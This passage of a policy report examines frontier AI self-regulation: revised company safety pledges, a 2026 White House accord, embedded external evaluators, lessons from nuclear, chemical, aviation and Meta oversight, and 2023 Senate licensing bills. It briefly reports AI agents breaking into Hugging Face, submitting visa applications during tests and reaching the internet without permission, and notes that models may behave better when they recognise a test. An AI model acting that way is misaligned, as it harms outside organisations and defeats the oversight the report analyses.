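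Some of the panel's evidence comes from the companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reports that the American and British AI safety institutes, METR and others tested early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. A questionnaire can reveal facts that a search of public documents would miss, but the company chooses what to disclose.

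### How companies rewrite their promises

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, until the safeguards caught up. This was the industry's best-known promise to stop. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Anthropic now plans to delay development only if it has a significant lead over its competitors and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. In place of the pledge, it promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports. METR has reviewed several of the reports, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

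Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It also found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company could not achieve the strongest safeguards without government help. Jared Kaplan, then its Responsible Scaling Officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were racing ahead.

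Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the Risk Reports but worried about losing the fixed thresholds. He told *Time* that without them, danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. He took the change as a sign that methods for measuring and reducing risk were falling behind the models.

The first reason is that a firm that tests alone loses customers to its rival, as in the release-or-test game. Anthropic may well be right. But the old pledge was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when stopping would put Anthropic at a disadvantage. The new one applies mainly when Anthropic is far enough ahead to delay without losing its lead.

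The old pledge was also less absolute than its reputation. From October 2024 the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, the same threshold without comparable protection. Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under its stricter security standard. Anthropic kept to its policy at that launch, but about a week earlier, in May 2025, it had dropped the requirement that the standard protect against the most sophisticated insiders.

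OpenAI added its own clause about rivals to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

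The argument for such clauses is that a second dangerous model adds little harm once the first is available. This is fairly convincing for a model that could help a terrorist, who needs only one, but weak for a model that escapes its developer's control, because every such model is a separate danger. A rival's release would not have made OpenAI's agents less likely to break into Hugging Face. If every company has a clause like this, one company's reckless release also gives all the others grounds to relax their commitments.

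### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The 2026 agreement's full title is "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence: A Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities". "SI" is the president's preferred name for AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*, Trump signed it on 29 September with six executives. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

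The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they don't hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
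2. **An internal checking team.** A team inside the company makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

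The first three layers follow the three lines of defence used in banking, except that the auditor in the third layer comes from outside the company. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warn that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. The accord also says it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law as the technology evolves.

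| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 by July 2024 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| Main promise | Test models, share information, protect weights | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds | Four layers of controls and audits |
| Must a company hold back a model that is too dangerous? | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline | None | February 2025 for the framework | None in the text |
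| Must it publish anything? | Yes, on models' abilities and limits | Yes, the framework and how it applies it | No |
| Penalty or named enforcer | None | None | None |

The accord is better than the 2023 commitments in one respect, because it addresses whether safety controls work inside the company, which is where the failures of 2026 happened. Several of the 2023 commitments had little to do with catastrophic accidents. But the accord sets no penalty and names nobody to enforce it. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and no one has to publish them. A company could therefore receive a damning audit, do little about it and still appear to be in good standing. Wang and colleagues concluded from the 2023 commitments that such promises should be precise and open to public verification, and the accord is neither.

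#### Dates, and progress so far

Officials and the six companies met on 3 December to set some deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they "will aim to" have the board committees meet by then to review compliance. These dates partly make up for the earlier lack of deadlines, although a company that misses one still faces no penalty.

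Anthropic and OpenAI were furthest along at that point, since both already had a board committee on safety and had announced outside evaluators. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (whose parent, SpaceX, attended the meeting) have taken no publicly known step under the accord beyond agreeing to the dates. Meta and xAI probably have the most to do, because neither had disclosed a dedicated safety body.

### The Super Intelligence Force

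The Super Intelligence task force ran the December meeting, according to The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). Trump created it on 4 October as the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*.

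The Force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what government should do. Its charter calls for addressing threats without overregulation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton has rejected a pause in developing more advanced models and thinks existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI.

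Clayton has nonetheless talked like an enforcer. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* covers an interview in which he said that Americans want the government to be a cop on the beat, and that a developer is responsible if its product hacks a website. He was responding partly to news that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. Officials told Anthropic to help the organisations affected and to prevent a repeat. The Force is also considering mandatory incident reporting.

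The Force has no statutory power to punish a company for ignoring the accord. The FTC could act if a company deceived the public about its compliance, but a company that publishes nothing about its audits gives the FTC few claims to challenge. The Force's influence comes mostly from its closeness to the president. After the Fable 5 shutdown, that may be enough to make a company take the Force seriously, but it depends on the president's priorities, which can change from month to month.

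### Did the embedded evaluators arrive?

On 12 September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same sort of access that Anthropic's employees have, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These pledges went further than the accord, which would let an auditor look only at safety controls and has no provision on access.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why access matters. Outside testers used to see mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release, when the company may already have been using the model internally for months. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use, as on the model. A model may also behave better if it recognises a test. Apollo argues that testing final versions could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose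 much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do embedded evaluations itself, but the facts of the breach support its argument.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's first named evaluator was an odd choice because it already had other business with the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic picked the consulting firm Accenture, which it would pay and had run a joint business group with since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses.

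METR is a better fit. On 15 October, less than five weeks after the pledge, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also named SecureBio, a biosecurity group, as an evaluator. METR probably has enough money to keep some independence, since it reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That partly answers Dave Karpf's question about who will pay the evaluators' salaries.

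The METR team has six people, and Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks, which Anthropic uses as its comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents and to leave some unread. So Anthropic has carried out its pledge on the scale of a pilot.

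#### OpenAI

OpenAI took two months to sign agreements with its four assessors, and they get much narrower access. Apollo's team also has six people, who will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or its intellectual property, but not just because it is unflattering.

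The other agreements vary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will set its own priorities, but within a single training run. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers understand what is happening inside their models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger behind thezvi, likens Goodfire's role to contract work. He is glad that OpenAI set up the scheme without being forced to, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. He also notes that OpenAI's announcement of the scheme didn't mention that promise.

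In September, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo's own agreement with OpenAI considerably restricts the evaluators' access, and none of the published terms require OpenAI to act on what Apollo finds.

The agreement is stronger on disclosing its limits, and readers should at least be able to see where evidence is missing. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report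 the refusal.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account.

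## How well has self-regulation worked in other industries?

Frontier developers have made joint safety promises only since 2023, too recently to tell whether such promises prevent disasters. Other dangerous industries have policed themselves for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. Supporters of self-regulation usually cite nuclear power, and critics cite chemicals. Boeing and Meta are narrower cases, in which a single company employed or funded the people who checked it.

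### Nuclear power

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the American utilities that ran reactors realised that a worse accident at any one plant could turn the public against all of them. Before the end of the year they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that all of them joined. The title of Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) refers to this shared risk. Rees, who drew on well over a hundred interviews, describes appalling safety practices before the accident and credits INPO with much of the improvement afterwards.

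INPO works mainly through inspections. Roughly every two years, a team of about 20 people spends two weeks at a plant. Many are experienced staff on loan from other utilities, so they know where problems are likely to go unnoticed. The team watches operators and maintenance crews at work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards, which often go beyond the law, and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but reveals them to the utilities' chief executives at a yearly meeting, where those with badly run plants have to face their peers.

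A bad grade also costs money. The utilities own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. A utility that left INPO would risk losing the insurance on its plants.

At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, pressure from other utilities worked only after the federal regulator had acted. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can shut them down, closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that their senior managers were to blame, and the chairman and president soon left.

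INPO has also called directly on the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Andrew King and Michael Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a member. The NRC then carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

Reactors ran better after 1979. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to roughly one a year by the early 1990s. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because the NRC also tightened its rules and stationed inspectors at every plant. *After Three Mile Island*, in The Nation, credits protest movements, new regulation and tougher enforcement. INPO also keeps its grades secret, so outsiders can't check them against what happened later. Inspectors from both bodies missed corrosion for years at the Davis-Besse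 plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the best-known success of self-regulation, operated in an industry that was already licensed. It added expertise and peer pressure to a regulator's powers, so its record doesn't show how well it would have worked alone.

### Chemicals

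The chemical industry tried something closer to pure self-regulation. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. According to King and Lenox, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so one company's carelessness hurt careful companies too. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body, launched a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it.

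The programme's six codes covered more than 100 management practices but set no results for companies to achieve. The pollution code called for an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and let each company decide what to reduce and by how much. As King and Lenox point out, a company could have satisfied this by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress each year, and the chief executive signed the form. No outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled anyone for poor performance.

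#### Did members cut pollution faster?

King and Lenox tested the programme with data from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register to which factories must report their emissions. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's total with the level expected for its size and industry.

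Large and well-known firms, which had reputations to protect, were more likely to be members. So were firms that polluted more than similar firms did. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members reduced pollution rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suspect that membership helped dirty companies hide, because signing the same codes as clean companies made them harder to tell apart.

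This is better evidence that Responsible Care failed to help than that it did harm. Members improved more slowly when measured against similar facilities, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency.

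The programme's effect is hard to measure mainly because companies chose whether to join. If those with the hardest pollution problems joined to get help, members would improve slowly even under a useful programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, therefore looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make the whole company more likely to join, which would bring a Dow plant in Louisiana into the programme too. But that pressure gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to be the programme's effect.

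A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that membership of the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with equivalent plants outside it. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of progress. The exact figure deserves some caution because an earlier version of the study, which used a smaller sample, found increases of 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution relative to plant size, and only in some of its calculations. Neither version found that members' plants became cleaner on average.

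#### Fewer accidents

The same two economists found a much more favourable result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A different statistical method also showed a reduction, but a much smaller one of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

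A programme would reduce accidents but not pollution probably because an explosion damages the company's own plant, injures its workers and makes the news, while a steady legal emission does none of these. If that is right, self-regulation works better on dangers that a company already has strong reasons to avoid. An AI company might likewise take great care to stop an agent from deleting a customer's files, but less care over a release that slightly raises the risk of a biological attack elsewhere.

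In 2005 the association began requiring certification by outside auditors, which critics had long wanted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found that this requirement had no statistically significant effect on accidents. The finding doesn't show whether certification reduced pollution, but it is a reason not to expect much from outside auditors alone.

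Responsible Care did seem to help the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one company did less harm to the others after the programme began. All members benefited, including those that hadn't reduced their pollution.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In aviation, the regulator handed part of its job to company staff. A new airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies its design. The FAA has always relied on manufacturers' engineers for much of this work. In 2019, its acting head told the Senate that doing everything itself would take about 10,000 more employees. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed the engineers who checked its designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA initially delegated about a third of the certification plans for the 737 MAX, and nearly nine in ten by late 2016.

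Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case a faulty sensor caused new flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots should learn about it didn't know about the change.

In an investigation published in September 2020, a House committee found that Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and considered the result catastrophic. Some of the engineers who represented the FAA inside Boeing knew this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences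 of reporting it.

Not everyone blamed delegation. An expert committee appointed by the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures, and that more direct FAA involvement would not necessarily have changed the outcome. Flying had also become extremely safe during decades of delegation. Congress kept the system but gave the FAA approval over the engineers who do the delegated work, and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them. The FAA also took back the final inspection of each new 737 MAX, and returned part of that job to Boeing only in 2025.

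The warnings inside Boeing achieved as little as those at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach, even though the law required certification before the aircraft could fly. A licence for an AI model would have the same weakness if the agency depended on the developer's staff to report the test results.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta set up its Oversight Board in 2020 to hear appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram. The board has more protection from management than most of the AI companies' own oversight bodies. Meta pays for it through an irrevocable trust, initially of $130 million, and can't dismiss its members, who include former judges and a former prime minister of Denmark. When the board rules that a post must stay up or come down, Meta has to comply unless that would break the law. In its first rulings, in January 2021, the board overturned four of the five Meta decisions it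 reviewed.

The Oversight Board's rulings bind Meta only on individual posts and on closely matching cases where the company can apply them. On general policy, the board can only make recommendations, which Meta must answer publicly but can reject. By the board's own count, Meta has fully or partly adopted, or says it is working on, most of these recommendations. The board therefore has influence, though a company can most easily accept advice that requires little sacrifice.

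The board also depends on Meta for information. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that a programme called cross-check had shielded millions of prominent users from normal rule enforcement. The board had asked about cross-check while considering Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook, and said afterwards that the company had not been "fully forthcoming".

In January 2025 Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech without consulting its Oversight Board. Three months later, the board complained that Meta had acted hastily and had not shown whether it had studied the effects on human rights. The changes affected far more people than all the board's rulings on individual posts, but the board had no power to stop them.

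An AI company could copy the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board and its members' secure terms of office. Copying the board's remit would be a mistake, because the board mostly reviews decisions after Meta has made them. Later review lets Meta restore a wrongly deleted post, but it would come too late for an AI developer to recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

### When do companies carry out what they promise?

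Trade programmes and company boards differ in too many ways for four cases to show which feature matters most. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied this question using a large sample of American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency and promised to police themselves in return for lower penalties. Short and Toffel examined which of these self-reporting sites then complied better with the law.

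Sites were more likely to keep the promise if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had a poor compliance record or had made it under an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because managers then saw it as something they had to do to get out of trouble. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

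These results give reason to doubt the White House accord. Six companies signed it soon after a series of breaches, while Congress was considering new laws, and no agency routinely inspects any of them. The comparison is loose, because breaking a pollution limit is much easier to define than running a careless AI test. But it suggests that how closely the companies are monitored over the following years matters more than the pressure under which they signed.

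### Does frontier AI meet the conditions for success?

King says in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes have outside pressure to discipline members, impartial checks on compliance and a forum for changing the rules. The accord provides for regular meetings and external auditors, but not for discipline. The table compares the two industry-wide programmes with frontier AI, using a slightly longer list of conditions.

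| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals, before outside certification | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | Yes, a few dozen utilities | No, 130 to 160 members and many more firms outside | Yes, six signed the accord |
| Shared harm to reputation | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Credible sanctions | Insurance costs, peer pressure, reports to the NRC | Expulsion, which the association never used | None in the accord |
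| Measurable performance | Shutdowns, radiation doses and others | Emissions, but the codes set no targets | No agreed measure |
| Regulator in reserve | One that could close a plant | One that enforced pollution law but not the codes | No dedicated federal agency |

The small number of firms is AI's most favourable condition for self-regulation. Six companies can easily meet, and each can see whether the others are taking part. But most of the utilities held local monopolies, so they could tell each other about near misses without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, staff and investors, so a frank account of a failed safeguard could help a rival. The companies also can't bring every important developer into the group, because some are in China and others release models that anyone can download.

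The AI companies share some of the harm when one of them fails. The Hugging Face breach led to bills that would bind all of them, just as Three Mile Island threatened every utility. However, customers who lose confidence in one AI company can switch to another within a day, which a utility's customers could not do, so an accident at OpenAI might increase Anthropic's sales.

*Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, argues that even when most companies comply voluntarily, their compliance may ultimately depend on someone forcing the free riders to comply too. A trade body is badly placed to do this because competition law limits how far rivals can punish each other. Utilities got around this limit through their insurer. AI companies could try the same, but the accord includes no such arrangement.

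Government has some power to intervene, as the Fable 5 shutdown and California's lawsuit against OpenAI show, but in both cases it improvised with laws written for other purposes. The NRC had inspectors at each plant and engineers who could judge whether INPO's findings were right. An AI auditor who discovered that a company was hiding a dangerous result would have no equivalent agency to report to.

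#### The missing measure of safety

The comparison with frontier AI fails most seriously on measurement. INPO could count unplanned shutdowns, and King and Lenox could add up pounds of toxic emissions, but there is no agreed measure of how safe a frontier developer is. Tests of dangerous capabilities show what a model can do, not how likely the company's controls are to fail.

There would be too few catastrophes to compare companies until it was too late. Nuclear engineers had the same problem and used smaller, more frequent failures as a warning sign. AI companies could similarly track how often agents reach the internet without permission, how often someone or something disables the monitoring, or how long it takes to trace an attack to a model. OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

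Such counts can mislead, because a company that monitors more closely will find more incidents. OpenAI might report more incidents after improving its monitoring, even if its agents were behaving better. Reactors also changed little for decades, so one year's figures could be compared with the next, while AI companies replace their models every few months. Even when an industry agrees on a measure, a company can make a bad assumption in applying it. Aviation's standard was that a catastrophic failure should happen less than once in a billion flight hours, but Boeing's analysis relied on a wrong assumption about how fast pilots would react.

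Researchers were able to find Responsible Care's weaknesses because a separate law made chemical plants report their emissions whether or not they belonged to the programme. They could therefore compare members with non-members using the same data. If all the leading AI companies join the same scheme at once, there will be no non-members to compare them with. Researchers would then need data from before the scheme began, and the accord's first deadline is 31 December 2026.

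## What did the 2023 Senate proposals contain, and why did none pass?

America's nuclear utilities inspected each other's reactors, backed by a federal regulator. Frontier AI developers have no such regulator, and in 2023 a few US senators tried to create one. Between May and September they published two bills and an outline for a third, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told senators at a hearing that he wanted a licensing agency. Neither bill reached a committee vote, and the outline never became a bill.

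### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Less than six months after ChatGPT's release, the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law met to discuss rules for AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. The witnesses were Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of the industry; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023).

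Altman wanted a new agency to license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and to withdraw the licence from developers that broke its safety standards. Before release, a model would have to pass tests showing, for example, that it couldn't copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts would audit the results, so the public wouldn't have to rely on the company or the agency alone.

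Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman what threshold the law should set for regulation. Altman thought one based on computing power would be easiest, though the agency would have to change it as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on dangerous capabilities. When Ossoff asked for examples, Altman named the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents. Under his approach, smaller companies and open-source developers would face lighter rules.

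Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was meant for much more powerful systems that might come later, not for what models could do in 2023. OpenAI was therefore asking for a rule that would have little immediate effect on it, although Altman said that the regulatory pressure should fall mainly on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders.

Marcus went further and called for a cabinet-level organisation. He said existing agencies could each deal with part of the problem, but the risks were so numerous and the technology moved so fast that someone needed to work on it full-time. His model was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before offering a product to 100 million people, a developer would have to argue that its benefits outweighed its harms, and outside scientists would review the argument. The agency would monitor the product after release and could recall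 it.

Montgomery disagreed with both of them. IBM favoured "precision regulation", which meant regulating particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, rather than the technology itself. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the country should have an agency to regulate the technology, she replied, "I don't think so." She told another senator that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields and that Congress shouldn't delay action on present risks. Later Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine the need for a nimble, specialised agency, and she said "absolutely". He then asked her to confirm for the record that Congress should try to design one, and she said yes, though most of her answer was about ensuring Congress had the skills and resources to regulate uses of AI.

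#### The senators' own doubts

Blumenthal had spent 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general and worried more about enforcement than about an agency's design. Congress could create ten new agencies, he said, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around 'em". By his count, government regulation had produced five failures for every success.

Hawley objected that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", meaning that they come to serve the industry they oversee. He proposed letting people harmed by AI sue its developers in federal court instead. Marcus answered that a lawsuit can take a decade and that existing law had gaps, for instance on mass-produced misinformation. When Hawley asked whether he really thought the courts would be slower than Congress, Marcus said that in some ways he did.

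The witnesses who supported an agency also saw dangers in it. Altman feared that badly designed rules would slow American companies while China caught up. Marcus feared rules that would do little except keep out small competitors, which could not afford to comply.

Graham had the fewest reservations. He pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power station without first getting a license from a commission. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had concluded that Congress could never keep up with technology and that "we absolutely have to have an agency". He announced that he and Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado would reintroduce their bill to create one, which they did two days later.

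### The Bennet–Welch bill

Bennet and Welch first proposed their commission in the previous Congress, to regulate companies such as Facebook and Google. In May 2023 they revised the bill to address AI in more detail. According to Akin's *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023), the new version explicitly covered algorithms that generate content or make decisions. It also required audits and public risk assessments from certain platforms. Press coverage focused on the AI provisions, and Nextgov's *Senators Introduce Bill to Create Digital and AI Oversight Agency* (2023) reported that the bill would give a commission more direct authority over "AI products and online platforms".

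The *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023), or S. 1671, is mostly about platforms. One of its eleven findings is that generative AI could magnify the harms that platforms already cause, such as disinformation and loss of privacy. The harms it lists do not include biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI.

The president would appoint five commissioners for five-year terms with the Senate's approval, and no more than three could belong to the same party. They could demand information from platforms, make rules and fine companies. The bill's contents list includes no licensing section. (One clause does mention a "licensee", which looks like a leftover from the 1934 law on broadcasting and telephones.)

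Bennet's office said in a one-page summary that the FTC and the Justice Department weren't enough because they lacked expert staff, had to cover the whole economy, and tended to act only after harm had occurred. The bill would have only partly addressed Blumenthal's worry about expertise. The commission would have had a research office with at least 20 dedicated employees and could have recruited unpaid software engineers to look for violations, but many of the best-qualified volunteers would presumably have worked in the industry.

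#### Would it have covered a chatbot?

The bill defines a digital platform as an online service that acts as an intermediary between users, and between users and goods or services. The definition specifically includes a service's own AI-generated content. But if a service had to be both kinds of intermediary to qualify, a chatbot that each person uses alone could have fallen outside the definition.

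The toughest rules were for "systemically important" platforms, a category that the Office of Senator Michael Bennet (2024) describes as open to additional regulation and oversight. To qualify, a platform needed significant engagement among its users, for example through groups or shared posts. Facebook met this test, but ChatGPT probably didn't, since Altman had just told the senators that it was a "single player experience". The bill also required the commission to decide whether to set audit requirements for these platforms' algorithms, but didn't require it to set any.

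#### The Code Council

An 18-member Code Council would have proposed technical standards and rules of conduct. Six seats would have gone to platforms, six to public-interest groups and academics, and six to technical experts. The council would have had to spend between 180 and 360 days on each proposal, and the commission would then have had to allow 45 to 90 days for public comment before deciding. A decision on a standard would have taken about seven to fifteen months, with formal rulemaking still to follow. The commission could also have written rules without the council, which would have been wise for anything urgent.

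A systemically important platform that filed its annual report late would have paid $10,000 a day for the first 30 days, or $300,000 in total. After that, the commission could have set a daily fine of up to 1 per cent of the company's global revenue for the previous year. If the cap applies to each day, as the wording suggests, a company with revenue of $20 billion could have been fined up to $200 million a day. People harmed by a platform could also have complained to the commission or sued in federal court.

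### The Warren–Graham bill

On 27 July Graham and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat with whom he rarely agrees, introduced a much stronger bill. *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency for AI and Other Digital Things* (Tech Policy Press, 2023) describes the 158-page proposal, which combined many ideas from earlier bills and added an Office of Licensing for Dominant Platforms.

The *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (S. 2597; U.S. Congress, 2023) would also have created a commission of five members with five-year terms. The president could have removed them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court struck down a similar protection at the FTC in 2026. The commission would have had authority over almost any company that handles personal data, but the heaviest duties would have applied only to dominant platforms.

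A platform counted as dominant if it was large in two ways and if other businesses depended on it to reach customers or obtain a necessary tool. The thresholds for size were lower for private companies than for listed ones:

- **Listed owner:** the platform has at least 50 million monthly users or 100,000 business users in the United States. It also has a billion users worldwide, or its owner has a market value or US sales above $550 billion.
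- **Private owner:** the platform has at least 25 million monthly users or 75,000 business users in the United States. It also has a billion users worldwide, or its owner has assets or operating earnings above $30 billion.

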